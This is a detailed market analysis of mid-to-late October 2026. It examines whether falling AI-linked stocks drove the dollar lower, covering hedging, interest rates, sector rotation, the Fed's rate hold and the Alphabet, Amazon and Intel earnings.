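Saravelos set out the argument, which he called the "AI dollar", more fully in late October. He estimated that foreigners own more than $20 trillion of American shares and that about 90% of that value comes from rising prices, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI最危险的交易或许不在科技股，而在美元* (2026). The rest, about $2 trillion on those figures, comes from net purchases.

This appears to be the source of the ratio commentators quote from his analysis, $10 to sell for every $1 bought. It compares the current value of foreigners' shares with the net sum they have spent on them, so it doesn't show how much they are selling or will sell. If American shares lost half their value, foreigners' $20 trillion would shrink to $10 trillion, but the exchange rate would move only if they sold, hedged or stopped buying.

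The ratio still helps in judging scale. Selling 5% of $20 trillion would raise $1 trillion, about as much as foreigners' net purchases of shares over a year.

It can mislead about who is likely to sell, though. Someone who has made ten times their money can sit through a large fall and still be well ahead, but many investors bought recently, at prices much closer to today's. Deutsche Bank's September report put foreign flows into US shares at $740 billion in 2025, and the second quarter of 2026 added more than $400 billion. Together that is over half of the $2 trillion in net purchases, if the figures are comparable. South Korea, with about 2% of world output, supplied roughly a tenth of the 2025 total. If Korean savers sold, the first effect would be on the won, which isn't in the dollar index.

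Saravelos proposed a test. If technology shares, the dollar and US real yields all fall together, investors are lowering their expectations for AI investment. If real yields stay high while shares fall, investors are more likely just cutting back positions that had grown too large.

Over the week of 12–16 October as a whole, the result was close to his warning. The Nasdaq and the dollar fell, and so did the 10-year Treasury yield, probably mostly because of its real part. Day by day the match is much poorer:

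| Day | Nasdaq | Dollar index | 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 13 Oct | −0.15% | −0.4% | Slightly lower |
| Wed 14 Oct | −1.88% | +0.4% | −2.5 basis points |
| Thu 15 Oct | +0.08% | −0.5% | −12.6 basis points |
| Fri 16 Oct | −2.14% | −0.2% | +1.3 basis points |

All three fell together only on Tuesday, when the Nasdaq barely moved. On the two days when technology shares fell hard, the dollar rose once and yields rose once. This doesn't refute Saravelos, because news can take more than a day to work through markets. But his pattern appears only when the days are added together, and the combined moves also reflect other news.

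华尔街见闻 reports a correlation of 0.97 between AI sentiment and the dollar over five days, from the brokerage StoneX. Five observations are very few, and two series that both drift downward for a week can easily have a correlation near 1 whatever the cause. Over twenty days the correlation was 0.31, so in a simple regression AI sentiment would account for about 10% (0.31 squared) of the dollar's movement.

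### Why hedging could matter more than selling

A foreign investor hedges the currency risk on American shares by agreeing to sell dollars at a fixed exchange rate on a later date, often one to three months away. If the dollar falls, the gain on the contract offsets the currency loss on the shares. The bank on the other side of the contract protects itself by selling dollars immediately, so a new hedge pushes the dollar down even though the investor keeps every share.

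Hedging has a cost, which follows approximately from interest rates:

yearly cost of hedging ≈ US short-term rate − home short-term rate

With the Fed's rate between 3.75% and 4% and the Swiss rate at zero, a Swiss investor gives up nearly 4% a year to hedge against a fall in the dollar. Torsten Slok of Apollo said in July that this cost was why most foreign buyers of American shares had left them unhedged, according to 金融界. If an AI bust led the Fed to cut its rate to 2%, the Swiss investor's cost would roughly halve, and more people would hedge just as they became more worried about the dollar.

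Going without a hedge also worked well when the dollar rose in market scares. If American shares fall 20% and the dollar rises 5%, an unhedged foreigner loses 16% in their own currency (0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84). If the dollar falls 5% instead, the loss is 24%. Saravelos argues that the dollar cushions foreigners when a shock comes from abroad and adds to their losses when it starts in the United States. A shock that starts in the United States therefore gives them a reason to hedge, and their hedging pushes the dollar lower, which gives others the same reason. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, found that hedging by investors outside the United States sped up an earlier fall in the dollar, in April 2025.

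There is little sign that foreign investors increased their hedging in October 2026. Their hedge ratio, the share of their holdings that they protect, fell to 44.5% that month (Baird-Remba, 2026, *Foreign investor hedges remain low despite US asset risks*), which suggests less hedging over the month as a whole. But the ratio also falls when a portfolio rises in value and its hedges stay the same size. A monthly figure could also hide a burst of hedging around 15 October.

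Existing hedges also work against Saravelos's loop. An investor who owns $100 of shares and has sold $44.50 of dollars forward has a hedge ratio of 44.5%. If the shares fall to $90, the same hedge covers 49% of them. To return to 44.5%, the investor needs only $40.05 of hedges, and so buys back $4.45. Investors who keep a fixed hedge ratio therefore buy dollars when share prices fall. The investor in this example would sell dollars on balance only to raise the ratio above 49%. Unhedged investors have no hedges to reduce, so they don't buy dollars in this way, and it matters a lot how many of them there are.

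### Lower interest rates could explain the whole fall

The fall in yields that week was enough to account for the dollar's decline, even if no foreigner sold a share. Suppose the 5-year Treasury yield falls by 0.12 percentage points and foreign yields stay where they are. Someone who holds dollars for five years will earn about 0.6% less in total. If investors still expect the same exchange rate five years from now, the dollar has to fall by about 0.6% today to make up for it:

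change in the dollar ≈ years × change in (US yield − foreign yield)

From the end of Wednesday to the end of Friday, the 5-year yield fell by 11.9 basis points, which implies a 0.6% fall in the dollar. The dollar index fell 0.7%. From the end of Tuesday, before the inflation report, the same calculation implies a 0.7% fall, but the index fell only 0.3%. Using 2-year yields, the implied fall is about 0.2% from either starting day, and using 10-year yields it is 1.1% to 1.4%. Foreign yields may have fallen too, which would make all of these estimates smaller. The rule is also a poor guide to currency moves over months. Still, the dollar fell about as much as lower rates would imply, leaving no clear excess to attribute to foreign selling.

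Reuters also linked Thursday's fall in the dollar to the Fed's patience. Juan Perez, a trading director at the payments company Monex USA, said the dollar was pausing after a rally that had begun in mid-September, when traders came to believe the Fed would raise rates to fight inflation. If he was right, traders had bought the dollar during the rally mostly because they expected higher rates, and less because of AI.

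Lower rates and the "AI dollar" overlap as explanations, because fears about AI capex were one reason yields fell. Wizman's version works mainly through yields, and the rate calculation supports it and the patient-Fed explanation equally well. Saravelos's version also requires foreigners to have sold or hedged their shares, and there is no good evidence that they did so in October.

Fear about the Middle East was also fading. Reuters' *Dollar holds 18-month high* (2026) reported that the index rose to an 18-month high of 102.58 on Monday 12 October on safe-haven demand, after the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, stepped up strikes on Saudi Arabia and two tankers were attacked. On Tuesday oil eased and the index lost most of that gain, according to *Dollar Index fällt vor US-VPI von seinem 18-Monats-Hoch zurück* (2026). So the dollar did attract safe-haven buying that week when the danger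 was abroad, which fits Saravelos's distinction between foreign and American shocks. It also means that part of the week's fall reversed a rise that had nothing to do with AI.

### Crowded bets and relief for the euro

By the week ending 7 October, speculators had about $36 billion of bets on a rising dollar, up from $8.4 billion three weeks earlier. Most of the new bets were against the euro. Traders close these bets by selling dollars, so closing many at once would amplify the dollar's fall, just as closing many bets against Treasuries would amplify the move in Treasuries.

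This probably made Thursday's fall somewhat faster. But $36 billion is small in a currency market that trades more than $9 trillion a day, although the published figure leaves out most bets that traders hold outside futures exchanges. The selling also didn't set off more selling. The index was still near 101.80 on Tuesday 20 October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Dollar Index Falls Below 102 Ahead of October Fed Meeting*, 2026), almost exactly where it had ended the previous week.

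The euro recovered partly because worries about French debt before the 2027 presidential election eased slightly. The gap between French and German 10-year yields had reached nearly 160 basis points in the week before the selloff, the widest since 2012, but narrowed to 140 by Monday 12 October. The euro dominates the dollar index, so the index falls when relief about France lifts the euro.

Had either France or bets against the euro been the main cause, the euro should have gained more than other currencies. It didn't.

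### How the franc, the yen and the euro compared

| Currency | Change against the dollar, week to Friday 16 October | Local news |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand dollar | +0.7% | — |
| Swiss franc | +0.61% | — |
| British pound | +0.5% | Economy unexpectedly grew in August |
| Euro | +0.3% | French bonds steadier than a week earlier |
| Japanese yen | +0.3% | — |
| Australian dollar | −0.5% | Employment unexpectedly fell |

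Reuters took these figures during Friday's trading. It recorded the franc's move in the New York morning and the others a few hours earlier in Asia. The dollar weakened further in between, so the gap between the franc and the others would be a little smaller than the table shows if all were measured at the same time.

On Thursday, the day of the largest fall in the index, the euro gained 0.48% against the dollar, the pound 0.45% and the yen 0.32%. Such similar gains suggest that the main news was about the dollar itself, and lower US interest rates would produce this pattern.

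Gordon Liao and Tony Zhang, in *The Hedging Channel of Exchange Rate Determination* (2020), found that in times of market stress the currencies of countries with large net savings abroad, such as Japan, tend to rise, and those of countries that owe money abroad tend to fall. They attribute much of this to hedging. Japanese insurers and pension funds own many foreign assets, and when markets become riskier they hedge more of them by selling dollars and buying yen.

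By that standard, the week doesn't look like stress. The New Zealand dollar is the currency of a net debtor, and investors usually sell it when they are afraid, yet it gained more than the franc and more than twice as much as the yen. The Australian dollar fell, but a bad jobs report explains that well enough. Late in October, several analysts described money moving to the yen and the franc whenever investors questioned AI share prices. For the week of 12–16 October, that description is reasonable for the franc but hard to support for the yen, which did no better than the euro.

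Even the franc's gain was not necessarily a sign of fear. The Swiss policy rate is already zero and, as Reuters noted, the Swiss central bank is unlikely to go lower. If weaker growth lowers interest rates everywhere, Swiss rates have the least room to fall, so the franc loses less of its appeal than other currencies. The franc was already rising before the inflation report and the slump in CoreWeave, after remarks by John Williams, president of the New York Fed, led traders to expect fewer US rate rises (*Schweizer Franken zieht an, da der US-Dollar angesichts dovisher Fed-Signale nachgibt* (2026)). On Thursday, *Schweizer Franken gewinnt an Boden, da der US-Dollar trotz heißer Inflationsdaten zurückgeht* (2026) attributed the franc's gain to both lower Treasury yields and anxiety about AI. The franc's status as a haven probably helped, but interest rates alone would have favored it.

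Lower interest rates therefore best explain the dollar's fall that week, and AI was one of several reasons rates fell. The bets on the dollar and the better news from France also contributed a little.

### When a panic would still lift the dollar

In the worst crises people buy dollars whatever they think of the American economy, so Donnelly went too far in calling the dollar's likely reaction to a serious repricing of the AI boom "unambiguously dollar bearish". In March 2020 the dollar index rose about 8% in less than two weeks, while the Fed was cutting its rate to near zero. Borrowers needed dollars to repay debts that lenders would no longer renew. The rise ended after the Fed lent large sums to foreign central banks, which passed the dollars on. 张 lists March 2020 and 2008 as the two cases that limit the bearish argument, and describes the demand for dollars in such a crisis as strong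 but brief.

Much of this debt is owed through currency contracts and doesn't appear as debt on borrowers' balance sheets. Claudio Borio, Robert McCauley and Patrick McGuire of the BIS estimated in *Dollar debt in FX swaps and forwards* (2022) that non-bank companies and funds outside the United States owed about $25 trillion this way, and that banks outside the United States owed more than $35 trillion.

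A currency hedge is one of these contracts. The investor with $100 of American shares has promised to deliver $44.50, but the money is tied up in the shares. Normally the bank renews the contract every few months. If banks became unwilling to renew, the investor would quickly have to sell shares to raise the dollars, or buy dollars in the currency market. New hedges therefore push the dollar down when investors add them, but they also increase the amount of dollars that foreigners would have to find if banks stopped renewing, which could push the dollar up. A long AI bust could plausibly weaken the dollar while investors add hedges, then make it jump suddenly if a large borrower's default frightened the banks.

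Safe-haven demand can also lift the dollar without a shortage. Zhengyang Jiang, Arvind Krishnamurthy and Hanno Lustig measured this demand in *Foreign Safe Asset Demand and the Dollar Exchange Rate* (2021) by comparing the yield on Treasuries with the yield on foreign government bonds after the cost of hedging. When Treasuries yield less, investors are giving up income for the safety and convenience of holding them. As the gap widens, the dollar rises at once and then gradually declines.

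On 15 October, Treasuries rallied and the dollar fell. If foreigners had been buying Treasuries mainly for safety, the dollar should have risen. Lower expectations for growth and for the Fed's rate help explain both moves, because they make Treasuries more valuable and the dollar less attractive.

Nothing in the week suggested a shortage of dollars. European and Asian shares rose on Friday, the VIX was below its long-run average, and the credit trouble was concentrated among companies that had borrowed to build for AI. Shaun Osborne, chief currency strategist at Scotiabank, saw only slight strain in credit default swap prices. On the dollar smile, the dollar moved from the right side toward the middle, and the week did not test the left side.

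Nelson thinks the dollar's direction depends mainly on whether trouble in technology shares becomes a specifically American credit and growth problem serious enough to change Fed policy. If it does, he expects the yen to gain most, unlike in October, when it lagged. He also points out that the inflation-adjusted, trade-weighted dollar has stayed above its post-1973 average for twelve years, the longest such run on record. It therefore has further to fall than it would from an ordinary level, although it was expensive for most of that time without falling.

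For now, US interest rates support the dollar, and 金融界's *外资创纪录涌入美股，美元却未必更安全？* (2026) found no lasting downtrend at the end of October. Dominic Bunning of Nomura thought foreigners were still inclined to buy when prices dipped, and that a real withdrawal could take months or years. On 20 November technology shares fell again, but this time demand for Treasuries kept the dollar index near a 19-month high, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Franc Gains Against Dollar as AI Worries Shake Markets* (2026). The franc still gained 0.24% against the dollar that day.

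## Why Exxon, Eli Lilly and Walmart rose while AI stocks fell

The dollar gave investors little protection in mid-October 2026, but some American shares did better. On Wednesday 14 October, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 2.62%, while health care rose 2.44% and consumer staples 2.38%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close drop as hot CPI revives Fed rate-hike bets* (2026). Energy gained 0.8%, and none of the other eight sectors rose.

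On Thursday health care gained another 1.84%, but energy was the worst sector, losing 1.55% while technology lost 0.54% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks recover as sliding Treasury yields offset hot inflation data*, 2026). On Friday the oil companies rose again while technology fell.

Exxon, Eli Lilly and Walmart became the standard examples of what investors bought in place of AI shares. Each of them also had reasons to rise that had little to do with AI:

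| Company | Date | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon | Mon 12 Oct | +1.9% | Brent crude rose 1.8% |
| Walmart | Thu 15 Oct | +1.47% | Deutsche Bank upgraded the stock |
| Exxon | Fri 16 Oct | +2.5% | Oil ended the week sharply higher |
| Eli Lilly | Tue 20 Oct | +3.49% | Progress with its metabolic drugs |

### Walmart and Eli Lilly

Deutsche Bank raised its rating on Walmart from "hold" to "buy" on 15 October. It expected profit margins to improve and thought high inflation could bring in more customers looking for lower prices. That argument didn't depend on AI shares falling. Inflation was also pushing up interest rates, which made data centers more expensive to finance. It could therefore help Walmart's shares and hurt CoreWeave's even if no investors sold CoreWeave to buy Walmart.

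The upgrade can't explain why the whole consumer staples sector rose 2.38% the day before. Wednesday's inflation report was, if anything, bad for most shares, because it made a Fed rate rise more likely. The most likely reason staples rose anyway is that investors wanted safer companies.

Health care's gain on Wednesday was partly a rebound. The sector had lost 1.33% on Tuesday, when Johnson & Johnson fell 5.73%, Xinhua reported. More than half of Wednesday's gain only made up that loss, but by Thursday's close the sector was 2.9% above Monday's close.

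Eli Lilly was trading near its highest price in a year on 15 October, according to MarketWatch, and Mike Thompson of Little Harbor Advisors took this as a promising sign for health care. But the gains behind that price may have come months earlier. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026) attributes Lilly's rise on 20 October to advances in its metabolic drugs, a group that includes treatments for diabetes and obesity.

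Other health care shares rose that day too. UnitedHealth gained about 3%, although Lilly's drug news gave investors no reason to buy an insurer. Reuters' *Dow leads Wall Street higher, investors focus on healthcare stocks* (2026) reported a record high for the sector, helped by Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Amgen. Subtracting the sector's gain of about 2% from Lilly's 3.49% leaves roughly 1.5 points for Lilly's own news. The true share is probably somewhat larger, because Lilly is big enough to move the sector's average.

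Jim Baird, chief investment officer at Plante Moran Financial Advisors, told Reuters that health care was benefiting as investors looked for opportunities outside technology. But technology shares hardly moved on 20 October, so buyers of health care weren't driving them down. Treasury yields eased that day after weak housing data, and lower yields tend to help shares whose value depends on profits many years away.

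Lilly is one of those shares. Its sales are defensive because patients need their medicine even in a recession, but investors also pay for the fast growth they expect from its newer drugs. Baystreet.ca described October's winners as low-growth companies, which doesn't fit Lilly.

### Exxon and the price of oil

Exxon's profits follow the oil price, which was rising because of the conflict in the Middle East. In the week of 12–16 October, Brent gained 4.7% and West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the American benchmark, gained 10.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Wall Street Falls as AI Stocks Slide and Oil Prices Surge* (2026). Xinhua reported that energy was already the best-performing sector on Monday 12 October, two days before the inflation report and the slump in CoreWeave. On Friday, when Exxon rose 2.5%, its rival Chevron rose 2.6%, according to Altoona Mirror's *US markets weighed down by an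 extended tech sell-off* (2026).

On most of these days oil rose and AI shares fell, so either move could have lifted Exxon. A day when both fell is a better test, because energy shares should have held up if investors were buying them as a refuge from AI, and dropped if investors were following the oil price.

On Monday 2 November, oil fell more than 7% on reports that the United States and Iran were exploring a diplomatic solution, and technology stocks lost 2.66%. Energy stocks lost 3.97%, the most of any sector, even though seven of the eleven sectors rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains* (2026). Energy had also lagged on 20 October, when oil dipped and health care reached a record. When energy stocks set a record on 23 October, The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026) attributed it to fears about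 Middle East supply.

On 2 November, energy shares lost a little under 0.6% for each 1% fall in oil. If the same ratio held on 14 October, the 0.35% rise in Brent would account for about 0.2 points of the energy sector's 0.8% gain, or the 1.01% rise in WTI would account for nearly 0.6 points. That leaves between 0.2 and 0.6 points for investors moving out of AI shares and for everything else. One day's ratio is weak evidence, but it suggests that the move out of AI shares helped energy much less than it helped health care or staples.

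On Tuesday 13 October, energy stocks rose 1.74% even though WTI rose only 0.3% and Brent fell by about 0.9%, calculated from the next day's prices and changes. Chipmakers led the market lower that day. Some investors probably moved from chips to oil producers, even if oil prices explain most of Exxon's gains.

Exxon can still be a useful holding beside AI shares. When expensive oil raises inflation and interest rates, AI companies pay more to borrow and Exxon earns more. But if AI companies cut their spending because customers don't want enough computing power, the economy weakens, demand for oil falls, and Exxon's shares probably fall too. Their rise in October is therefore little evidence of how they would do in that kind of AI bust.

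### Rotation, and how it differs from leaving the stock market

When investors rotate from one group of shares to another, they change the prices of both. A fund that wants to sell Nvidia has to accept a lower price to find a buyer. It then offers a higher price for Walmart until an owner agrees to sell. Money doesn't flow out of Nvidia and into Walmart, because another investor buys every share the fund sells.

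A fund that leaves the stock market also sells Nvidia shares, but it keeps the cash or buys Treasuries. Nvidia's price falls just as much, but no new demand raises Walmart's.

AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that other shares must rise a lot to make up for their losses. If AI-linked shares have a weight w in an index and fall by d, the index stays level only if the other shares rise by:

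required rise = w × d ÷ (1 − w)

If AI-linked shares make up 45% of the index and fall 3%, they take 1.35% off the index. The other 55% would have to gain about 2.5% (1.35 ÷ 0.55) to offset that.

The same assumption gives a rough measure of each day's rotation. If the 45% moved in line with the technology sector on Wednesday 14 October, it took about 1.2% off the S&P 500. The index lost 1.11%, so the other shares gained about 0.1% on average, compared with the 2.1% needed to keep the index flat. On Thursday they gained about 1.0%, more than the 0.4% needed, so the index finished higher.

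There was therefore rather little rotation on Wednesday, the day analysts called a preview. Investors bid up health care and staples but sold much else. Shares in smaller companies fell as much as the Nasdaq. AP's *US stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026) attributes this to those companies' need to borrow. Bank of America lost 4.8% after disappointing results, and GE Vernova, which sells equipment to power data centers, lost 6.2%. Apple, which gained 0.5%, was the only one of the seven largest technology companies to rise, according to 凤凰网's *美股“红色十月”警报* (2026).

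Thursday is the better example. The S&P 500 made up its morning losses and closed higher as investors worried about AI moved into health care and consumer shares, Reuters reported. Strong profits also lifted the market, according to Choe (2026) in *Wall Street muscles higher despite more swings for AI stocks*. Treasuries had their biggest rally of the week, so some investors did leave the stock market. Kiplinger's *Stocks Churn Up Even as Tech Gets Chipped* described money going into both bonds and other shares.

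The S&P 500 lost 1.1% on Friday, but only slightly more than half of its members fell. Sixty-eight of the 75 technology companies fell. That implies roughly 190 of the other 425 or so companies fell, or about 45%, so most companies outside technology probably didn't. They were too small to offset the losses at Broadcom, Meta and Alphabet.

Chip stocks also fell that week partly for a reason that gave investors no cause to sell other shares. EconoTimes reported that advances by ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory-chip maker, set off heavy losses in memory-chip stocks. Micron fell 14.6% over the week and SK Hynix fell 24.3%. A new competitor is bad for Micron but could lower memory prices for data center builders.

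The rotation partly reversed on Monday 19 October. Technology gained 1.19%, while utilities lost 1.97% and real estate 1.17%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares rebound* (2026). The 10-year Treasury yield rose by roughly 5 basis points that day. Utilities and property companies borrow heavily and pay steady dividends, so higher yields might have pushed their shares down even if investors had not returned to chip stocks.

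### What a VIX near 17 meant

The VIX, the gauge of expected swings in the S&P 500, stood near 17 on both Wednesday and Thursday. The figure is an annual rate in percent. Dividing it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move:

17 ÷ √252 ≈ 1.1%

Wednesday's 1.11% fall was about what a VIX of 17 implies for an ordinary day. It attracted attention partly because the S&P 500 had gone 53 trading days without a fall of 1%, its longest such run since January 2020, as 凤凰网 reported. The pandemic crash began in February 2020, so a long calm is evidently a poor guide to the following month.

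A VIX of 17 looks strangely low in a week when the chip index lost 11.4%, its worst since April 2025. Rotation helps to explain this. Imagine an index with two equal halves, each with a volatility of 25%. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the index has a volatility of about 24%. If one half tends to rise slightly when the other falls, with a correlation of −0.1, the volatility of the index is only about 17%:

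index volatility = 25% × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)

The shares are equally volatile in both cases. A low VIX in October was therefore partly a result of rotation, so it isn't separate evidence that investors were relaxed. In this example, the VIX could jump by 40% if all the shares began falling together, without any single share becoming more volatile.

The credit market was less calm. On 14 October, investors worried about technology shares and credit at the same time. Matt Maley, chief strategist at the brokerage Miller Tabak, pointed out that these worries had usually come at different times.

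### Could other companies contain an AI bust?

October's selloff may suggest that an AI bust would hurt the owners of AI shares and largely spare everyone else. The Dow gained 0.7% in the week the chip index lost 11.4%. MarketWatch noted that rotation into other stocks had also limited the damage to the main indexes in July. Ron Albahary, chief investment officer of LNW, expected investors to become "much more discriminating" about which companies could earn enough to justify their debts. If he is right, weak borrowers such as CoreWeave could fail while stronger companies keep building.

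Fund managers who pick their own stocks also had money to buy shares if prices fell further. They had missed the record rally, and their positions were in the bottom third of their range, according to Deutsche Bank data cited by 凤凰网. But computer-driven funds had kept adding shares during the 53 calm days. Such funds often sell when volatility rises, which could offset some of that buying.

But rotation can't keep the index level in a large AI bust. If AI-linked shares are 45% of the index and lose half their value, the rest would have to rise 41%. It's hard to see why Walmart or Eli Lilly should be worth 41% more because data-center construction has stopped. Even optimists can reasonably expect only that other companies will hold their value, in which case the index would still lose 22.5%.

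On the pessimistic reading, rotation is an early stage of a wider selloff. Investors first sell the companies that depend directly on AI capex and buy others. If that spending falls, suppliers lose orders and cut jobs, and households that have lost money on shares spend less. Sales then weaken at companies that had seemed safe, leaving investors with no shares to rotate into.

Some of the stocks that served as refuges in October were also exposed to AI spending. On 20 October the industrial company 3M led the Dow with a gain of 5.78%, as strategists described a move away from AI stocks. Its good news included higher profits and an expanded data-center partnership with Amazon, so an investor who sold Nvidia to buy 3M still had some exposure to AI capex.

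How much households cut their spending depends on how much wealth they lose and for how long. Gita Gopinath's scenario implies that they spend about 3.5 cents less for each dollar lost. At that rate, the $2.2 trillion that chip shares lost in July would lower spending by $77 billion a year, even if Americans had borne the entire loss. That is about 0.4% of consumer spending, too little to do Walmart much harm. A selloff the size of July's or mid-October's could therefore end with investors moving money into other stocks without harming the economy, but a crash on the scale Gopinath described, nine times as large as July's, could still cause a recession.

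The economy outside AI was mixed. Pending home sales fell 7.3% in September to the lowest level since records began in 2001, and homebuilders' confidence in October was at its lowest since 2012, largely because mortgages had become so expensive. Factory activity, by contrast, expanded in October for the fifteenth month in a row. If an AI bust lowered interest rates, homebuilders would get some relief, which supports the optimistic reading. But the fall of 14 basis points in mid-October was much too small to help them much.

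Exxon, Walmart and Eli Lilly would probably not suffer at the same time. Oil prices drop quickly when traders expect weaker demand, so Exxon's shares could fall early. Walmart's sales would hold up longer, and it might gain customers from more expensive shops. Most of Lilly's patients would keep taking their medicine, although some who pay for obesity drugs themselves might stop.

Three days in October were too few for lower AI spending to show up in other companies' sales, so the rise in their shares fits both readings. The selloff on 5 November was broader and fits the pessimistic reading better. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Dow 3.4%, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), which also reported that the AI boom was driving much of US economic growth. The Dow's percentage loss was about three-quarters of the S&P 500's that day, compared with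 less than a tenth on 14 October.

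## The second test: Alphabet, Intel and the last week of October

If the moves of 14–16 October previewed an AI bust, similar moves should have followed when AI shares had another bad week a fortnight later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6% on Thursday 29 October after reporting its results, and Intel fell 28.6% on Friday. Treasuries rallied on both days. Most shares outside technology rose on Thursday and roughly held their value on Friday, but the dollar hardly moved.

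### Bank of America changes its mind about bonds

Bank of America's equity derivatives team was worried about rising yields at the start of October. A 5-year Treasury auction had just priced at 5.033%, the first above 5% since 2007, and demand relative to the amount on offer was the weakest since 2018. Share prices had not reacted. The team's explanation was that investors expected so much growth from AI that they bought shares after every dip, 华尔街见闻 reported on 4 October. The team called this an "AI put", after the option that protects its owner when prices fall.

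The team warned that if investors became less confident in AI, they would cut their growth forecasts and every other risk would look larger. The article applies this to government debt, because the hope that the United States can grow its way out of $40 trillion of debt depends largely on AI. On that argument, Treasuries might not rally in an AI selloff, because weaker growth would lower yields but doubts about government finances would raise the term premium.

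At that point the team recommended buying put spreads on TLT, a fund that holds long-term Treasuries, as protection against higher yields. The buyer of a put spread pays for the right to sell at one price and recovers part of the cost by selling someone else the right to sell at a lower price. The position pays out if the fund's price falls, up to the gap between the two prices. If the fund's price rises instead, the buyer loses what the spread cost.

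Bonds rose, and by about 27 October Bank of America had found that they were rallying when AI shares fell, which they had not done for most of a year. The bank read the change as a sign that investors had begun to treat a fall in AI shares as a growth shock. The July crash fits the earlier pattern. The 10-year yield rose by about 30 basis points, so bond prices fell, while the chip index lost a fifth of its value.

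The second half is harder to judge because one day can dominate a measure covering only a few weeks. On Thursday 22 October the Nasdaq lost 2.6% and the 10-year yield fell 19.3 basis points to 4.952%, its largest daily move since March 2023, according to MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026). The yield had moved that far on only 15 days in the previous decade. The fall was nearer 16 basis points, still very large, when measured from the 5.111% that Reuters quoted the afternoon before, as given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Diverge as Investors Weigh AI Funding Risks* (2026).

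Bond managers gave AI as only one of the reasons for the rally. Robert Tipp, head of global bonds at PGIM Credit, also named the fighting in the Middle East and France's worsening problems. Many investors had positioned themselves for several more Fed rate rises and had to change course quickly, which helps explain why the 2-year yield fell 18.8 basis points, almost as much as the 10-year. Dustin Reid of Mackenzie Investments put more weight on fears of "an AI overextension", though he too saw signs that investors were closing bets against Treasuries. Tipp called the rally "a take-back trade" and did not think investors were betting on a recession. If he was right, the day strengthened the statistical link between bonds and AI shares but gave little support to the growth-shock reading.

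### The Fed holds its rate

By the evening of Wednesday 28 October the 10-year yield was back at 5.05%, and the S&P 500 had risen three days in a row. That afternoon the Fed left its rate at 3.75% to 4%, as investors had expected from futures prices. The vote was 10 to 2 (EconoTimes, *Fed Holds Rates at 3.75% to 4% as Warsh Seeks More Evidence*, 2026). Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted to raise the rate by a quarter point (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). No governor and regional president had dissented together since 1992 (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026).

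Kevin Warsh described an economy with no sign of a growth shock. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), he said the economy appeared to have grown faster in the third quarter than its 2.4% pace in the first half, and that capital spending, led by high technology, made up a historically high share of GDP. He also said that inflation was too high, and that the committee had noticed "bouts of volatility and shifting correlations" in financial markets and was not surprised by them. He did not say which correlations.

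Warsh's remarks on credit matter more for an AI bust. He said borrowing conditions had tightened for some businesses and households since the September rate rise, and investors had become "somewhat more discerning" about where they put their money. He counted both as progress towards stable prices. If a few data-center companies can't borrow, a Fed that welcomes tighter credit is unlikely to respond by cutting its rate quickly. Treasuries could still gain, but mostly because investors would stop expecting further rate rises.

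Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, noted that Fed officials had signaled they might raise rates again by the end of the year. Angelo Kourkafas of the brokerage Edward Jones thought October's decision looked like a pause in the rate rises rather than the end of them, because growth was strong and inflation persistent.

### Alphabet, Amazon and Intel report

Alphabet published its results after the market closed that Wednesday. Revenue had grown 25% to $127.6 billion, but analysts had expected $128.0 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). That 0.3% shortfall is too small by itself to justify the worst day in the history of the company's Class A shares.

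Investors were more concerned about free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in the quarter and ended with free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, so its operations brought in about $42.3 billion. Free cash flow had already been negative in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026). The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) puts that outflow at $5.9 billion.

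Google's cloud revenue doubled, so demand for AI was strong, but search advertising grew 12% and missed expectations for the second quarter running. *谷歌重挫超12%！纳指跌近1.4%* (楚楚, 2026) reports the company's explanation that people were searching much more in AI Mode, which so far earns less from advertising. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson pointed out that search advertising has high profit margins and pays for much of Alphabet's AI construction. AI Mode was therefore reducing the income that funded this construction.

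Alphabet kept its plan to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and expected to spend significantly more in 2027. That is good for chipmakers in the short run, yet the chip index fell 1.4% on Thursday. Microsoft, which had a healthy free cash flow of $18.6 billion, also fell slightly. It sold $25 billion of bonds the same day, according to AsiaOne's *Amazon burns cash, Intel flags weak PC demand* (2026).

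Amazon and Intel reported on Thursday evening. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion, and it spent about 99% of that on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of only $1.2 billion (Amazon, 2026). By the autumn it was spending more cash than it brought in, and it forecast lower holiday sales than analysts expected. Its shares fell 4.25% on Thursday before the results came out and another 7% in after-hours trading, but they finished Friday only 1.4% below Thursday's close.

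Intel's fall was much larger but harder to connect with an AI bust. The company said demand for personal computers had slowed and might stay weak through 2027. Data centers were buying so many memory chips that the chips had become scarce and expensive, which raised the price of PCs. High AI capex was therefore hurting Intel, and if AI companies stopped building data centers, memory would get cheaper and PC sales should improve. An explosion at a factory in Israel had also shut production for two weeks, reducing revenue by about $600 million over two quarters.

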